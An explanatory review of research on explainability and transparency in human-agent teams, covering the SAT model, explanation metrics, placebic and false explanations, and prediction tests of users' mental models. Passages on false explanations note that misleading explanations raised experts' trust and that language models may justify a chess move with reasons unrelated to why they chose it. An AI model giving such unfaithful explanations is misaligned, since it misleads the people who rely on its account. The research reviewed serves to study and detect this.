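# Measuring the explainability of autonomous agents, and how transparency affects trust in human-agent teams

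## What do explainability and transparency mean for an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal without step-by-step instructions from a person. Examples include robots that carry supplies for soldiers and programs that plan routes for drones. People who work with such an agent often cannot see why it does what it does, yet they have to decide whether to follow its advice, leave a task to it or step in. Researchers in explainability and transparency study what the agent should tell them and whether telling them helps. These researchers include computer scientists, roboticists and psychologists, and military laboratories have done much of the work on agents that advise an operator.

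In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates directed simulated uninhabited vehicles. On each mission, a map showed a search area and two vehicles that could reach it, such as a drone and a boat. The operator had 25 seconds to send the better one, based on journey time, fuel use and how easily a third party could spot it. The weight of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower any of the three values. A program called the Recommender made the same comparison and recommended one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. Its Plan A was the wrong vehicle on a quarter of the missions.

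An operator who sees only the words "Plan A" can either follow the advice or redo the whole calculation. The sparser of the two displays in the experiment came close to this. Besides the recommended choice, it showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quantity, using larger table rows for heavier weights. The fuller display also showed the reasons, with a graph for each quantity that compared the two vehicles. Each bar showed the vehicle's forecast score, and the symbols above it showed which conditions the Recommender had taken into account and how much each had added or subtracted. If there was rain on the drone's route but no rain symbol above its bar, the operator could see that the Recommender had not accounted for the rain. About half of the participants also saw the Recommender's confidence level for each piece of advice, either "highly" confident, which they had learned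 meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) lists the usual properties of an agent: it runs for a significant time without human intervention, communicates with people or other agents, perceives its environment and reacts to it, and acts in anticipation of future events. On this account, agents range from thermostats to systems that learn. The Recommender is a fairly limited agent that gives advice and never moves a vehicle itself. The kind of agent people worked with matters because a result obtained with an adviser that waits for a yes or no may not apply to a robot that is already moving.

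An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. The Recommender's policy is roughly to correct each score for the conditions on the route, weigh the scores and propose the vehicle that scores best overall. People may want to know why it chose the boat this time, or how it chooses in general. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call an explanation of a single outcome local and one of all outcomes global.

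The operator and the Recommender form a small human-agent team, meaning one or more people and one or more agents who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, caution that "team" is only a metaphor here. People decide with rules of thumb, emotion and imagery as well as logic, while an agent works from a formal model of a narrow part of the world. Agents also lack a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute thoughts and intentions to others. A human colleague can often guess what a partner needs to hear, but an agent's designers usually have to decide this in advance.

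### Overlapping words

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli et al., 2019) defines explainability as an agent's ability to provide information about its inner workings from which an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. The definition is for robots and virtual characters, which can use social cues such as gaze and speech, but without that condition it fits the Recommender equally well. A persuasive case for Plan A that had no connection with the Recommender's calculation would not count as an explanation, because it would reveal nothing about the Recommender's inner workings. A printout of the program code would also fail for most operators, because they could infer nothing from it.

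Other authors use different terms for much the same idea. Among the 32 papers that Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed, 12 had "transparency" in the title and nine had "explainability", including two that had both. The rest used expressivity, understandability, predictability or communicability, or no such term. Legibility, another common term, refers to actions that an agent makes explicit by design so that an onlooker can read its purpose from its behaviour. The reviewers nevertheless found that all the definitions concern a capability of the agent or system, treat its internal workings as the thing to be explained, and assume a human audience.

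Rosenfeld and Richardson place explainability elsewhere, in the head of the user. For them it is the user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and they write it as

E = I(L(R × F, T)).

L is the algorithm that the agent has learned from a set of records R, each described by features F, together with the targets T that it must predict. I is an interpretation that takes L, R, F and T as input and returns a representation of L's logic. E is the user's understanding of that representation, so two users can get different E from the same I. In this framework, "transparent" applies only when the user can readily understand I and I matches L. A small decision tree can meet both conditions, but a deep neural network does not because it needs a separate tool to explain it. Many researchers call the match between I and L fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what produced the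 behaviour.

An agent's ability to explain itself and its use of that ability need separate names, whichever words an author prefers. Explainability is the agent's ability to give informative accounts of itself. Transparency is how much the agent or its interface discloses about its plans, reasoning and expected outcomes. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft varied transparency, because they changed how much of the Recommender's working the operator saw while the Recommender itself worked the same way behind both displays.

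Some definitions of transparency include its intended effects. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an experimental study of how people comply with automation, adopts a definition from the trust researchers Lee and See, in which transparency communicates information that allows operators to form an appropriate mental model and appropriate trust. Read strictly, this definition means that a display that misled its users was not transparent, so no experiment could find that transparency misleads people. If transparency is defined only by what a system discloses, experiments can test how it affects users.

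### The SAT model

The most widely used scale of disclosure in military studies is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, which divides situation awareness into perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. A fighter pilot perceives three enemy aircraft flying close together, comprehends what their grouping and location indicate about their aims, and projects how likely they are to attack. Chen and colleagues asked what an agent would have to disclose to give its operator the same kind of awareness of the agent.

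Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, and supports perception. Bhaskara collects messages from two experiments of the mid-2010s, by Mercado and colleagues and by Stowers and colleagues, in which a simulated planning agent recommended ways to deploy unmanned vehicles. In a message with only level 1 information, the agent told the operator to send a named vehicle to search near a friendly boat, without giving a reason.

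Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the agent considered, and it supports comprehension. In Stowers and colleagues' study, the agent explained that one vehicle, Hawk, was the fastest aircraft available and that another, Panther, had technology for avoiding pedestrians.

At level 3, the agent discloses the outcome it expects, the chance of success and the uncertainty around both. This forecast supports projection. The same agent predicted that Hawk would arrive first. In the fullest version, it added that it was assuming a quick search but could not be certain how long the search would take.

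In Endsley's theory, each stage builds on the one below, whereas Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects of what an agent discloses. An operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome (levels 1 and 3), not the reasoning.

Most experimenters still add the levels cumulatively. A typical study compares level 1 with levels 1 and 2, and then with all three, so it can show what a forecast adds to reasons but not what a forecast does alone. The same label also covers different content in different studies. Mercado and colleagues included uncertainty in their top display, while Stowers and colleagues separated it from the forecast. In a convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016), the most transparent version added only the age of the report the agent had relied on. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft kept the Recommender's stated confidence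 separate from level 3, arguing that a probability of being right gives no insight into how the advice came about. Two studies of "high transparency" may therefore use displays that have little in common.

In the original SAT model, information flows only from agent to person. Lyons had already argued in 2013, according to Bhaskara, that a robot should also communicate its awareness of the human: who is responsible for which task, and whether the operator seems tired or distressed. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended the model along these lines, so that both partners disclose their goals, reasoning and projections, and keep doing so as the situation changes. They imagine a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. An obstacle on the way to the tree makes the vehicle change its forecast,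 and what it learns there changes its reasoning about the route to the sign. When it gets stuck in mud on that route, its forecast turns out to be wrong and it has to make a new plan. A human teammate can step in at any point by correcting the plan, questioning the reasoning or supplying facts that the agent lacks.

Barnes and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the need for surveillance grows. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then assess its revised plan, or can propose using an aircraft and have the agent work out the consequences. The operator remains in charge throughout. When Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues set out this extension, it was a proposal based on experiments in which information passed mainly from agent to person. Barnes and colleagues add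 that the decisions in the SAT experiments were static, with each trial "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on earlier trials.

### From explanation to performance

Most studies assume that disclosure affects trust and performance by improving a person's understanding of the agent. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes this process as a chain. Initial instruction gives a person a first mental model, an internal picture of how the agent works that the person uses to predict what it will do. Good explanations improve that model, and a better model leads to appropriate trust in the agent and better performance with it. The paper presents the chain as a hypothesis and calls for separate kinds of measure at different points along it.

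Judges who did not help build the system can rate whether an explanation is clear and precise. Users can report their satisfaction with it, which Hoffman and colleagues define as the degree to which people feel that they understand. Researchers have to probe users' mental models to find out whether they actually do. Trust, reliance and the joint performance of person and machine each need their own measures.

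The Recommender shows how a link might fail. An operator could like the graphs and never notice that the program sometimes leaves out a condition on the route. Another could notice this but, with little time left, accept Plan A anyway. The fuller display could also improve performance without changing anyone's understanding of how the program works. It put a green border around the bar of the vehicle that the Recommender judged better, which might speed up decisions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft measured accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability, but not situation awareness or mental models. Their data can therefore connect the display with accuracy and trust but cannot establish that better understanding was the reason. After reviewing the experiments available in 2017, Bhaskara also asked for research into the psychological processes behind the effects.

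Transparency is meant to produce calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the agent's actual reliability. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If transparency reveals that an agent performs poorly, trust should fall. A higher trust score is therefore not evidence of a benefit unless we also know how good the agent was.

### How the experiments work

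A between-subjects design gives different people different treatments, while a within-subjects design gives each person all of them. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft combined the two. Every participant completed 100 missions with the sparse display and 100 with the full one, in an order that varied between people. The Recommender's confidence was shown to 67 participants and hidden from the other 64. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between groups and so needs fewer participants, but what someone learns under one display may carry over to the next. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used three within-subjects conditions in the same vehicle task: low transparency, high transparency and a level each participant chose.

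In the 2024 experiment, participants rated their workload lower with the fuller display. This was a main effect of transparency, meaning its effect averaged over the other factors. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Transparency did not interact with the presence of confidence statements, since the fuller display reduced rated workload about equally whether or not participants saw these statements. Among participants who saw them, transparency did interact with the level of confidence stated. Missions with "highly" confident advice felt easier than missions with "somewhat" confident advice, and the difference was larger with the fuller display (d = 0.25) than with the sparser one (d = 0.13). Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and a value of about 0.2 is considered small.

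An average can hide interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues predicted in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) that extra information about the vehicles would help operators most when the system made no recommendation. Instead, the information improved decisions only when the system also made a recommendation.

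## Can explainability be measured by its effects on people?

Researchers can judge an explanation without showing it to anyone, for example by counting the rules in it or checking whether the symbols on the Recommender's display match the corrections that the program made. They can also show the explanation to people and measure its downstream effects, which are changes in a person or team, such as a change in how often operators send the wrong vehicle. The two approaches can give different results, because an accurate explanation may not improve its reader's understanding, and an inaccurate one may still make people faster or more trusting.

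### Scoring the explanation or the system

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recommends scoring explanations directly because he distrusts many user studies. Explanations often come from a separate, simpler model that imitates the agent after the event. Rosenfeld cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that if this model follows a different logic from the agent's, it is unclear what a study of its explanations evaluates, and if it follows the same logic, the designers could use it instead of the agent. Users may be happy with such explanations anyway, and researchers who expect them to work may design studies that confirm that they do. Rosenfeld also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made performance worse. That finding came from a user study, however, and inspecting the explanations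 would probably not have revealed it.

Rosenfeld's running example is an imaginary program that finds cancer in medical images with 99.5% accuracy, against 97% for radiologists. The program and the radiologists miss different cancers, so a radiologist who knew when to overrule the program could do better than either alone. Rosenfeld proposes four measures of such a program's explainability, called D, R, F and S.

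D is the difference in performance between an opaque program, or black box, and a transparent model, whose logic people can follow. Suppose the black box is right 99.5% of the time and the best transparent model 95.5%, so D is 0.04. Rosenfeld subtracts a penalty δ for the loss of transparency from the black box's performance, P<sub>b</sub>, and compares the result with the transparent model's performance, P<sub>t</sub>. The black box is worth using only if δ is below 0.04. If a transparent model built on a few well-chosen features reached 99%, δ would have to be below 0.005.

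Rosenfeld also uses δ for the measured gap itself and concludes that two models with no gap are equivalent. They may not be, because two programs that each misjudge five scans in 100 may misjudge entirely different ones and so disagree about ten. A small D is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, and a researcher has to compare an explanation with the agent case by case to know whether they match.

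R penalises long explanations. The penalty is λ × L, where

L = size(m) − c if this is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

Here size(m) is the number of rules in the explanation, c is the number of rules allowed without penalty, and λ is the penalty for each additional rule. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, a five-rule explanation loses 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 from its performance score. F applies the same formula to the number of features, or input variables, behind the explanation. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven might be a suitable number to allow without penalty, based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory.

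S measures stability. The researcher resamples the data slightly, generates the explanation again and compares the two versions, for example by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both versions divided by the number in at least one. If one version includes journey time, fuel and rain, and the other includes journey time, fuel and wind, they share two features out of four and the similarity is 0.5. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

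According to Rosenfeld, these measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias because they do not depend on the task or the method of explanation. But someone still has to choose λ and c, which he proposes to set by theory or by user studies. Whether a sixth rule makes an explanation harder for radiologists to use, for example, depends on the radiologists. An uninformative explanation can also score well. A program that always displayed "I chose the best option" would have one rule, no features and perfect stability, so it would incur no penalty under R, F or S.

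Another metric, the Degree of Explainability, would probably detect that trick. It builds on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it. Software based on language models extracts the facts in a text and estimates how well they answer questions such as why and how. The metric works for any kind of system because it needs only the text, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the answers are true of the agent. Its developers also relied on people to check whether the score was meaningful, testing it on a healthcare system and a finance system in experiments and user studies with more than 190 participants.

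*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a way to assess a whole system without reducing the result to a number. An assessor ticks boxes and writes short answers. Some entries concern access to the source code, the training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field. Others record whether users can find out how the system works in general and how well it works. The longest part covers explanations of individual decisions: whether users can question them interactively, whether they come with a level of confidence, and whether they refer to things like goals, beliefs or features of the data. The assessor also lists the questions the system can answer, including "why?", "why not?" and "what if?".

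The scoresheet includes veracity, which is close to what others call fidelity. The assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and notes what the developers did to ensure it. Winikoff and colleagues are most confident in explanations that come directly from the part of the system that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did. A separate explanatory model needs to be tested against the system's behaviour.

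A buyer can compare completed sheets and see, for example, that one product cannot answer "why not?" questions. For the Recommender's fuller display, an assessor could tick the box for contrastive explanations, because the graphs compare the two vehicles, but could not tick the box for interactivity. The completed sheet would describe the display accurately, but the buyer could not learn from it whether an operator with 25 seconds to decide is better off with the graphs.

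### Trust, robustness and efficiency

Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from 2009 to 2019 on robots and virtual characters and found that researchers who measured downstream effects looked mainly at trust, robustness and efficiency. They define trust to include both a person's willingness to accept the agent's decisions and plans and their confidence about its inner workings, as reported in questionnaires. Robustness means avoiding failures, and researchers often measure it by counting how many times people and agents reach a goal. Efficiency is how quickly they reach it, in clock time or in steps.

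| Effect of explainability | Positive | Negative | Not significant | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The figures are numbers of papers, and one paper can appear in several rows. Wallkötter and colleagues conclude that some form of explainability seems clearly better than none, but its effect on efficiency is mixed. They suggest that explanations prevent mistakes but take time to present and read, which may cancel out the time saved.

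The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study's chance of getting a statistically significant result depends heavily on its size. A result is statistically significant if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance when there is no real effect. Suppose that explanations raise some score by 0.3 standard deviations. A conventional test would detect this in about one study in five with 30 people in each group, and in about four in five with 175 in each group. Ten small studies would typically produce two significant results and ten large studies would produce eight, even though the effect was the same throughout. The tally also leaves out how large any effect was.

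The absence of negative results is hard to interpret too. People who design an explanation usually hope it will work, and journals tend to prefer positive findings, so explanations that did harm may never have reached the reviewers. Of the 18 entries for trust, eight come from papers without a statistical test. Three papers count as positive for both trust and robustness, so the rows do not provide independent support.

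The rows also combine very different measurements. Many researchers wrote their own trust questionnaires. The reviewers counted "accuracy" as robustness in one paper, where it meant a robot's performance after people had taught it, and as trust in another, where it meant people's own rating of how well they could predict a robot's moves. One of the three positive results for efficiency comes from a paper in which participants only read about a hypothetical robot and gave their opinions. The table may also be incomplete. The reviewers' text cites a 2015 experiment by Boyce and colleagues as finding no significant effect on robustness, but the table does not list it under robustness.

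*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveys a wider set of user studies, covering explanations for AI models in general, and found a less favourable pattern. Among the papers that compared explanations with none, or with randomly generated ones, about half found that explanations raised trust and the other half could not confirm it. This survey also counts papers, so it has the same weaknesses as the earlier one and cannot refute it. But it shows how much the answer depends on which papers the reviewers include.

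### Why measure effects at all?

Poor counting is a reason to run better experiments, but the case for measuring effects does not depend on the count. People explain things to each other for a purpose. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a researcher has to settle the goal and the audience before choosing a measure. They write about agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault in such an agent may be no use to a customer who needs to know when to trust it. A score that depends only on the explanation cannot capture this difference, because the explanation is the same in both cases.

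In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's solution to a problem was correct. People who already knew the answer judged most accurately when they saw the solution alone, while people who could not solve the problem did better when they also saw an explanation. An average over all participants would have hidden this difference. However, participants classified their own familiarity with each problem, and familiar problems may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

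Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. They object to relying only on ratings of satisfaction or understanding, because answers can change with the wording of the question and the make-up of the sample. For developers looking for faults, most of their proposed measures test whether a person can predict what the agent will do. For teams, they propose measuring the score on the joint task, the time taken and the number of conflicts, such as two partners attempting the same job or blocking each other.

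Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the team measures with a thought experiment set in a small game world. An agent controls a soldier, a person controls a villager who grows crops, and skeletons attack them both. Without communication, the two might stay side by side for safety and get little farming done. If the soldier announces that it is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south, the villager can move closer and keep working. Over many such exchanges, useful explanations should lead to a higher score. Gyevnar and Towers report no trial of the game, and they point out that a team can score well without any explanation, that conflicts are difficult to measure and that response times are very noisy.

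They would keep the questionnaires as a supplement. If people feel confident after an explanation but perform badly, the mismatch shows that the explanation has given them strong but mistaken beliefs.

In real workplaces, someone first has to find out which actions matter. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using a system that recommended drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that placed students in courses. Each person looked at a mock screen and described what they would do and what they would need to know. From the interviews, Mansi and colleagues compiled a catalogue linking 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or asking for information about the AI, and others outside it, such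 as telephoning a pharmacist.

A developer can use the catalogue to make testable predictions. For example, the developer might predict that listing the variables behind a recommended dose will lead more doctors to check for a drug that the system has overlooked. The screen did not respond to clicks, and the participants described what they would do in an imagined case, so the catalogue itself is not evidence that explanations have such effects.

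Mansi and colleagues also count changes of mind as actions. One doctor, asked what they would do after seeing the variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." Gyevnar and Towers want measures of observable behaviour, and by their standard this answer would be a self-report. The disagreement matters because a developer who counts a reported change in trust as an action is again relying on questionnaires.

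Both versions of actionability face a further difficulty because an explanation can change behaviour for the worse, for example by persuading a doctor to give the wrong dose. To judge whether an explanation is good, researchers therefore have to measure whether the new behaviour is better and whether the explanation's content caused it.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its content. Extra text may make people look at a problem for longer, or make the system seem carefully made. The simplest control is a second group that uses the same agent, with the same accuracy, but sees no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend this for every study. They add that the control group could see a plain description of the agent's next action, so that any further gain from a full explanation would have to come from the reasons it gives.

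However, a group without an explanation also has less to read. To separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having text, researchers use placebo, or "placebic", explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain nothing the person didn't already know. For the Recommender, this might be a sentence stating that Plan A is recommended because it scored best on the weighted factors.

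The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

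Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a phone app that recommended meals. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third read about calories and nutritional values and saw how certain the system was. On nearly all the trust questions, the typical answer was higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

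These numbers are too small to give more than a hint, and Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The "real" explanations were also longer than the placebic ones, so the groups differed in more than content. More seriously, the app was a mock-up without a working algorithm. Its detailed explanations described a calculation that never took place, so the study compared two kinds of text, neither of which had any fidelity to a real program.

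Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested larger groups on tasks with right answers. In the chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), online workers practised on puzzles while an agent recommended moves. One group read placebic messages, such as "This move is the most advantageous." For the same puzzle, another group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which names a tactic they could use again. The workers then solved further puzzles without explanations. Those who had read about the tactics did significantly better than those who had read placebic messages.

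Their next experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), had 189 participants choose the age at which imaginary people should claim US Social Security pensions. All participants saw the best answer after each of ten practice cases. One group of 63 got nothing more, another also got placebic explanations from an agent, and the third got informative ones. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic text stated only that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The informative text, which was almost the same length, explained that someone with a long life ahead gains from higher monthly payments. In another published example, the placebic text was the longer one.

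In ten test cases without help, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.87 years after none. The difference between informative and placebic explanations was significant (p = .0025). An equivalence test showed that the errors after placebic explanations and after no explanations differed by less than half a year. Yet the two groups that had worked with the agent differed in their satisfaction with it by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed the difference in what people had learned.

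The choice of control group also affects the conclusion. Compared with no explanation, informative explanations did not significantly reduce the error (p = .07), although they did raise participants' accuracy bonuses. The placebo comparison shows whether content matters, but a designer deciding whether to add explanations at all needs the comparison with no explanation. Placebic text may also distract people slightly, which would account for some of the gap between the two explanation groups.

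These participants learned chess tactics and pension rules. The researchers wrote the messages themselves and did not test whether people could tell when the agent was wrong. The experiments are good evidence that informative content can teach, but teaching is only one purpose of an explanation in a human-agent team.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers to test explanations of household electricity forecasts. Explanations produced by the same process had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity in an earlier study. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgements, the explanations never improved the models' accuracy. They raised the models' stated confidence, but a placebo control indicated that this came from the presence of the text rather than its content. The result casts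 doubt on text-quality scores as a measure of usefulness, but it does not show how people would have reacted.

### False explanations

Unlike placebic explanations, which are empty but true, some explanations are false. A good experiment on fidelity keeps the agent's answers fixed and changes only whether its explanations are true. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, did this with a system that answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. They divided 160 online workers into four groups. The first worked without the system's answers, and the second saw the answers but no explanations. The third also saw which segments of the video had led to each answer and how strongly the system had detected each action, object and place. The fourth saw the answers with highlights and scores that belonged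 to other questions. The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly in all three groups that saw its answers.

People with true explanations made the fewest errors. People with swapped explanations made more errors than those who saw only the system's answers and those who had no help from the system, but they were significantly faster than those who saw only the answers. In Wallkötter and colleagues' categories, the swapped explanations improved efficiency but harmed robustness, so a researcher who measured only speed would have judged them a success.

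Participants who saw the false explanations agreed with the system less often than any other group that saw its answers, and rejected many answers that were right. Nourani and colleagues suggest that these participants lost trust and became quick to dismiss the system, or that they put in less effort. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, report a similar reaction to an AI that predicted whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed its predictions when it gave plausible explanations unrelated to its real workings than when it gave none.

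False explanations can also raise trust. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports a study of 41 domain experts in which misleading explanations led participants to trust a black-box model that they found untrustworthy when they could see how it really worked. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. One likely reason for the contrast with the cooking-video study is that people there could check the videos themselves and saw the correct answer after every question, while experts who see only an explanation that leaves out race have no such check. If so, an experiment in which people can easily spot false explanations will underestimate the danger of convincing ones.

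People don't reliably notice when an explanation is unfaithful, so fidelity has to be tested separately. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, devised a test for language models that explain their chess moves. She removed every direct mention of the move from an explanation and asked another model to identify the move. In one comparison on 50 puzzles, the second model named the right move 4.7% of the time from the board alone and 7.3% of the time with the masked explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the unmasked explanation, it succeeded 68% of the time. This suggests that the explanations identified the move mostly by naming it.

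The result depends on which model does the guessing. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations, and when it tried to recover its own moves from the masked text on the full set of 200 puzzles, it succeeded about 39% of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that the explanations fit the moves, because a model could choose a move for one reason and justify it convincingly with another.

Winikoff and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which a researcher changes the stated reason and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the Recommender's display attributes a boat's advantage to rain on the drone's route, the researcher can remove the rain and run the program again. The drone's score should rise by the amount the display had subtracted for rain. If it does not, the display misdescribes the calculation, even if it helps the people who use it.

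## How can we test whether people understand an agent?

A researcher can test the Recommender's explanation by removing the rain and running the system again, but has to test the operator to find out whether they understood it. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. Hoffman and colleagues list 11 ways of doing this in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), including asking people to think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, or look for mistakes planted in an explanation. Thinking aloud yields rich information, but the transcripts take a long time to analyse. A prediction task is quicker. The participant sees a case and predicts what the system will do, and the researcher compares the prediction with what the system does.

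### Predicting what the soldier will do

Gyevnar and Towers describe four tasks of this kind, set in their grid-based game world of soldiers, villagers and skeletons, where trees, rocks and water block movement. The participant has to work out what the agent's soldier is doing.

In the simplest task, the participant picks the soldier's next action from a list: north, south, east, west or attack. The explanation they see beforehand might show the agent's Q-values in various situations, which are its estimates of the total future reward from each possible action. In the example, the soldier moves north to protect the villager from the easternmost skeleton. A correct answer suggests that the participant can follow the agent's policy in that situation, but it reveals little about whether they understand the longer plan, because an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal. The explanation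 also can't include the next action, since participants could copy it, and this excludes much of what the SAT model puts at level 1.

Participants can also guess. Take an invented experiment in which people who have seen an explanation predict 60% of the soldier's actions correctly, and a control group without one predicts 50%. With five possible actions, random guessing gives 20%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share of answers they know is

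(p − g) / (1 − g),

where p is the proportion they get right and g is the proportion they would get right by guessing. For the group with the explanation, this is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50. For the control group, it is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.375. On this estimate the explanation added 12.5 percentage points, and people could work out most of the rest by looking at the map.

However, people rarely guess at random. If the soldier goes north half the time, someone who always answers "north" will score 50% without understanding anything, and the formula will still give them a corrected score of 37.5%. People in a control group can exploit the same pattern, so the difference between the groups is better evidence than either group's corrected score.

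Researchers can also test whether people understand what the soldier is trying to achieve over a whole game. They train several agents in the same world, each with a different reward function (the rule that gives the agent points), so that the right answer is known. One soldier might earn points for protecting the villager, another only for killing skeletons and a third for dying as soon as possible. The participant sees an explanation of one soldier's behaviour and picks its goal from a list. The odd goals make guessing harder, because a participant who assumes that every soldier is sensible will get them wrong. The task doesn't work if the explanation states the goal, and training a separate agent for every goal takes extra work.

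Sub-goals lie between these extremes. Researchers ask participants what the soldier is trying to do over its next few actions, such as cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of it or head for the skeletons' cave. An explanation can mention the next step or the final goal without giving away the answer, so researchers can test a wider range of explanations this way. But sub-goals have no agreed definition, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label the situations by hand, in which case a high score means that participants agree with the researchers about what the soldier is trying to do. Participants might also guess the sub-goal from the map, for example if a bridge is right in front of the soldier.

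In the fourth task, the participant identifies what would have to change for the soldier to act differently. If π(s) is the action that policy π chooses in situation s, the participant looks for a changed situation s′ in which π(s′) is a different action, or one particular action. The options might be to remove the nearest skeleton, remove the farther bridge or move the villager. In the example, moving the villager three tiles closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. A correct answer shows that the participant knows which features of the situation the policy depends on, and the researcher can check the answer by running the agent in the changed situation. With three options, however, a participant who guesses will be right a third of the time, and can improve those odds by choosing a drastic change, which is likely to alter the action somehow. Asking for the smallest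 change that works makes guessing harder, but finding that change takes a lot of computation. The task is unsuitable for testing counterfactual explanations, such as "I would have attacked if the villager had been closer", because they usually contain the answer.

An explanation may still be good if it gives away the answer to a test question. When the soldier announces that it is about to cross the bridge, the message is useful because the villager does not have to work this out. Researchers can keep such messages in a study by explaining some situations and testing people on others, much as Shymanski and colleagues did with their chess puzzles. This would measure what people learned from the messages rather than how much the messages help at the time.

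### A trial with Ms. Pac-Man

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and tested the goal task on 100 online participants. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each. Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

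| Explanation | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 0.37 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 0.13 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 0.05 |
| Heat map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | −0.03 |

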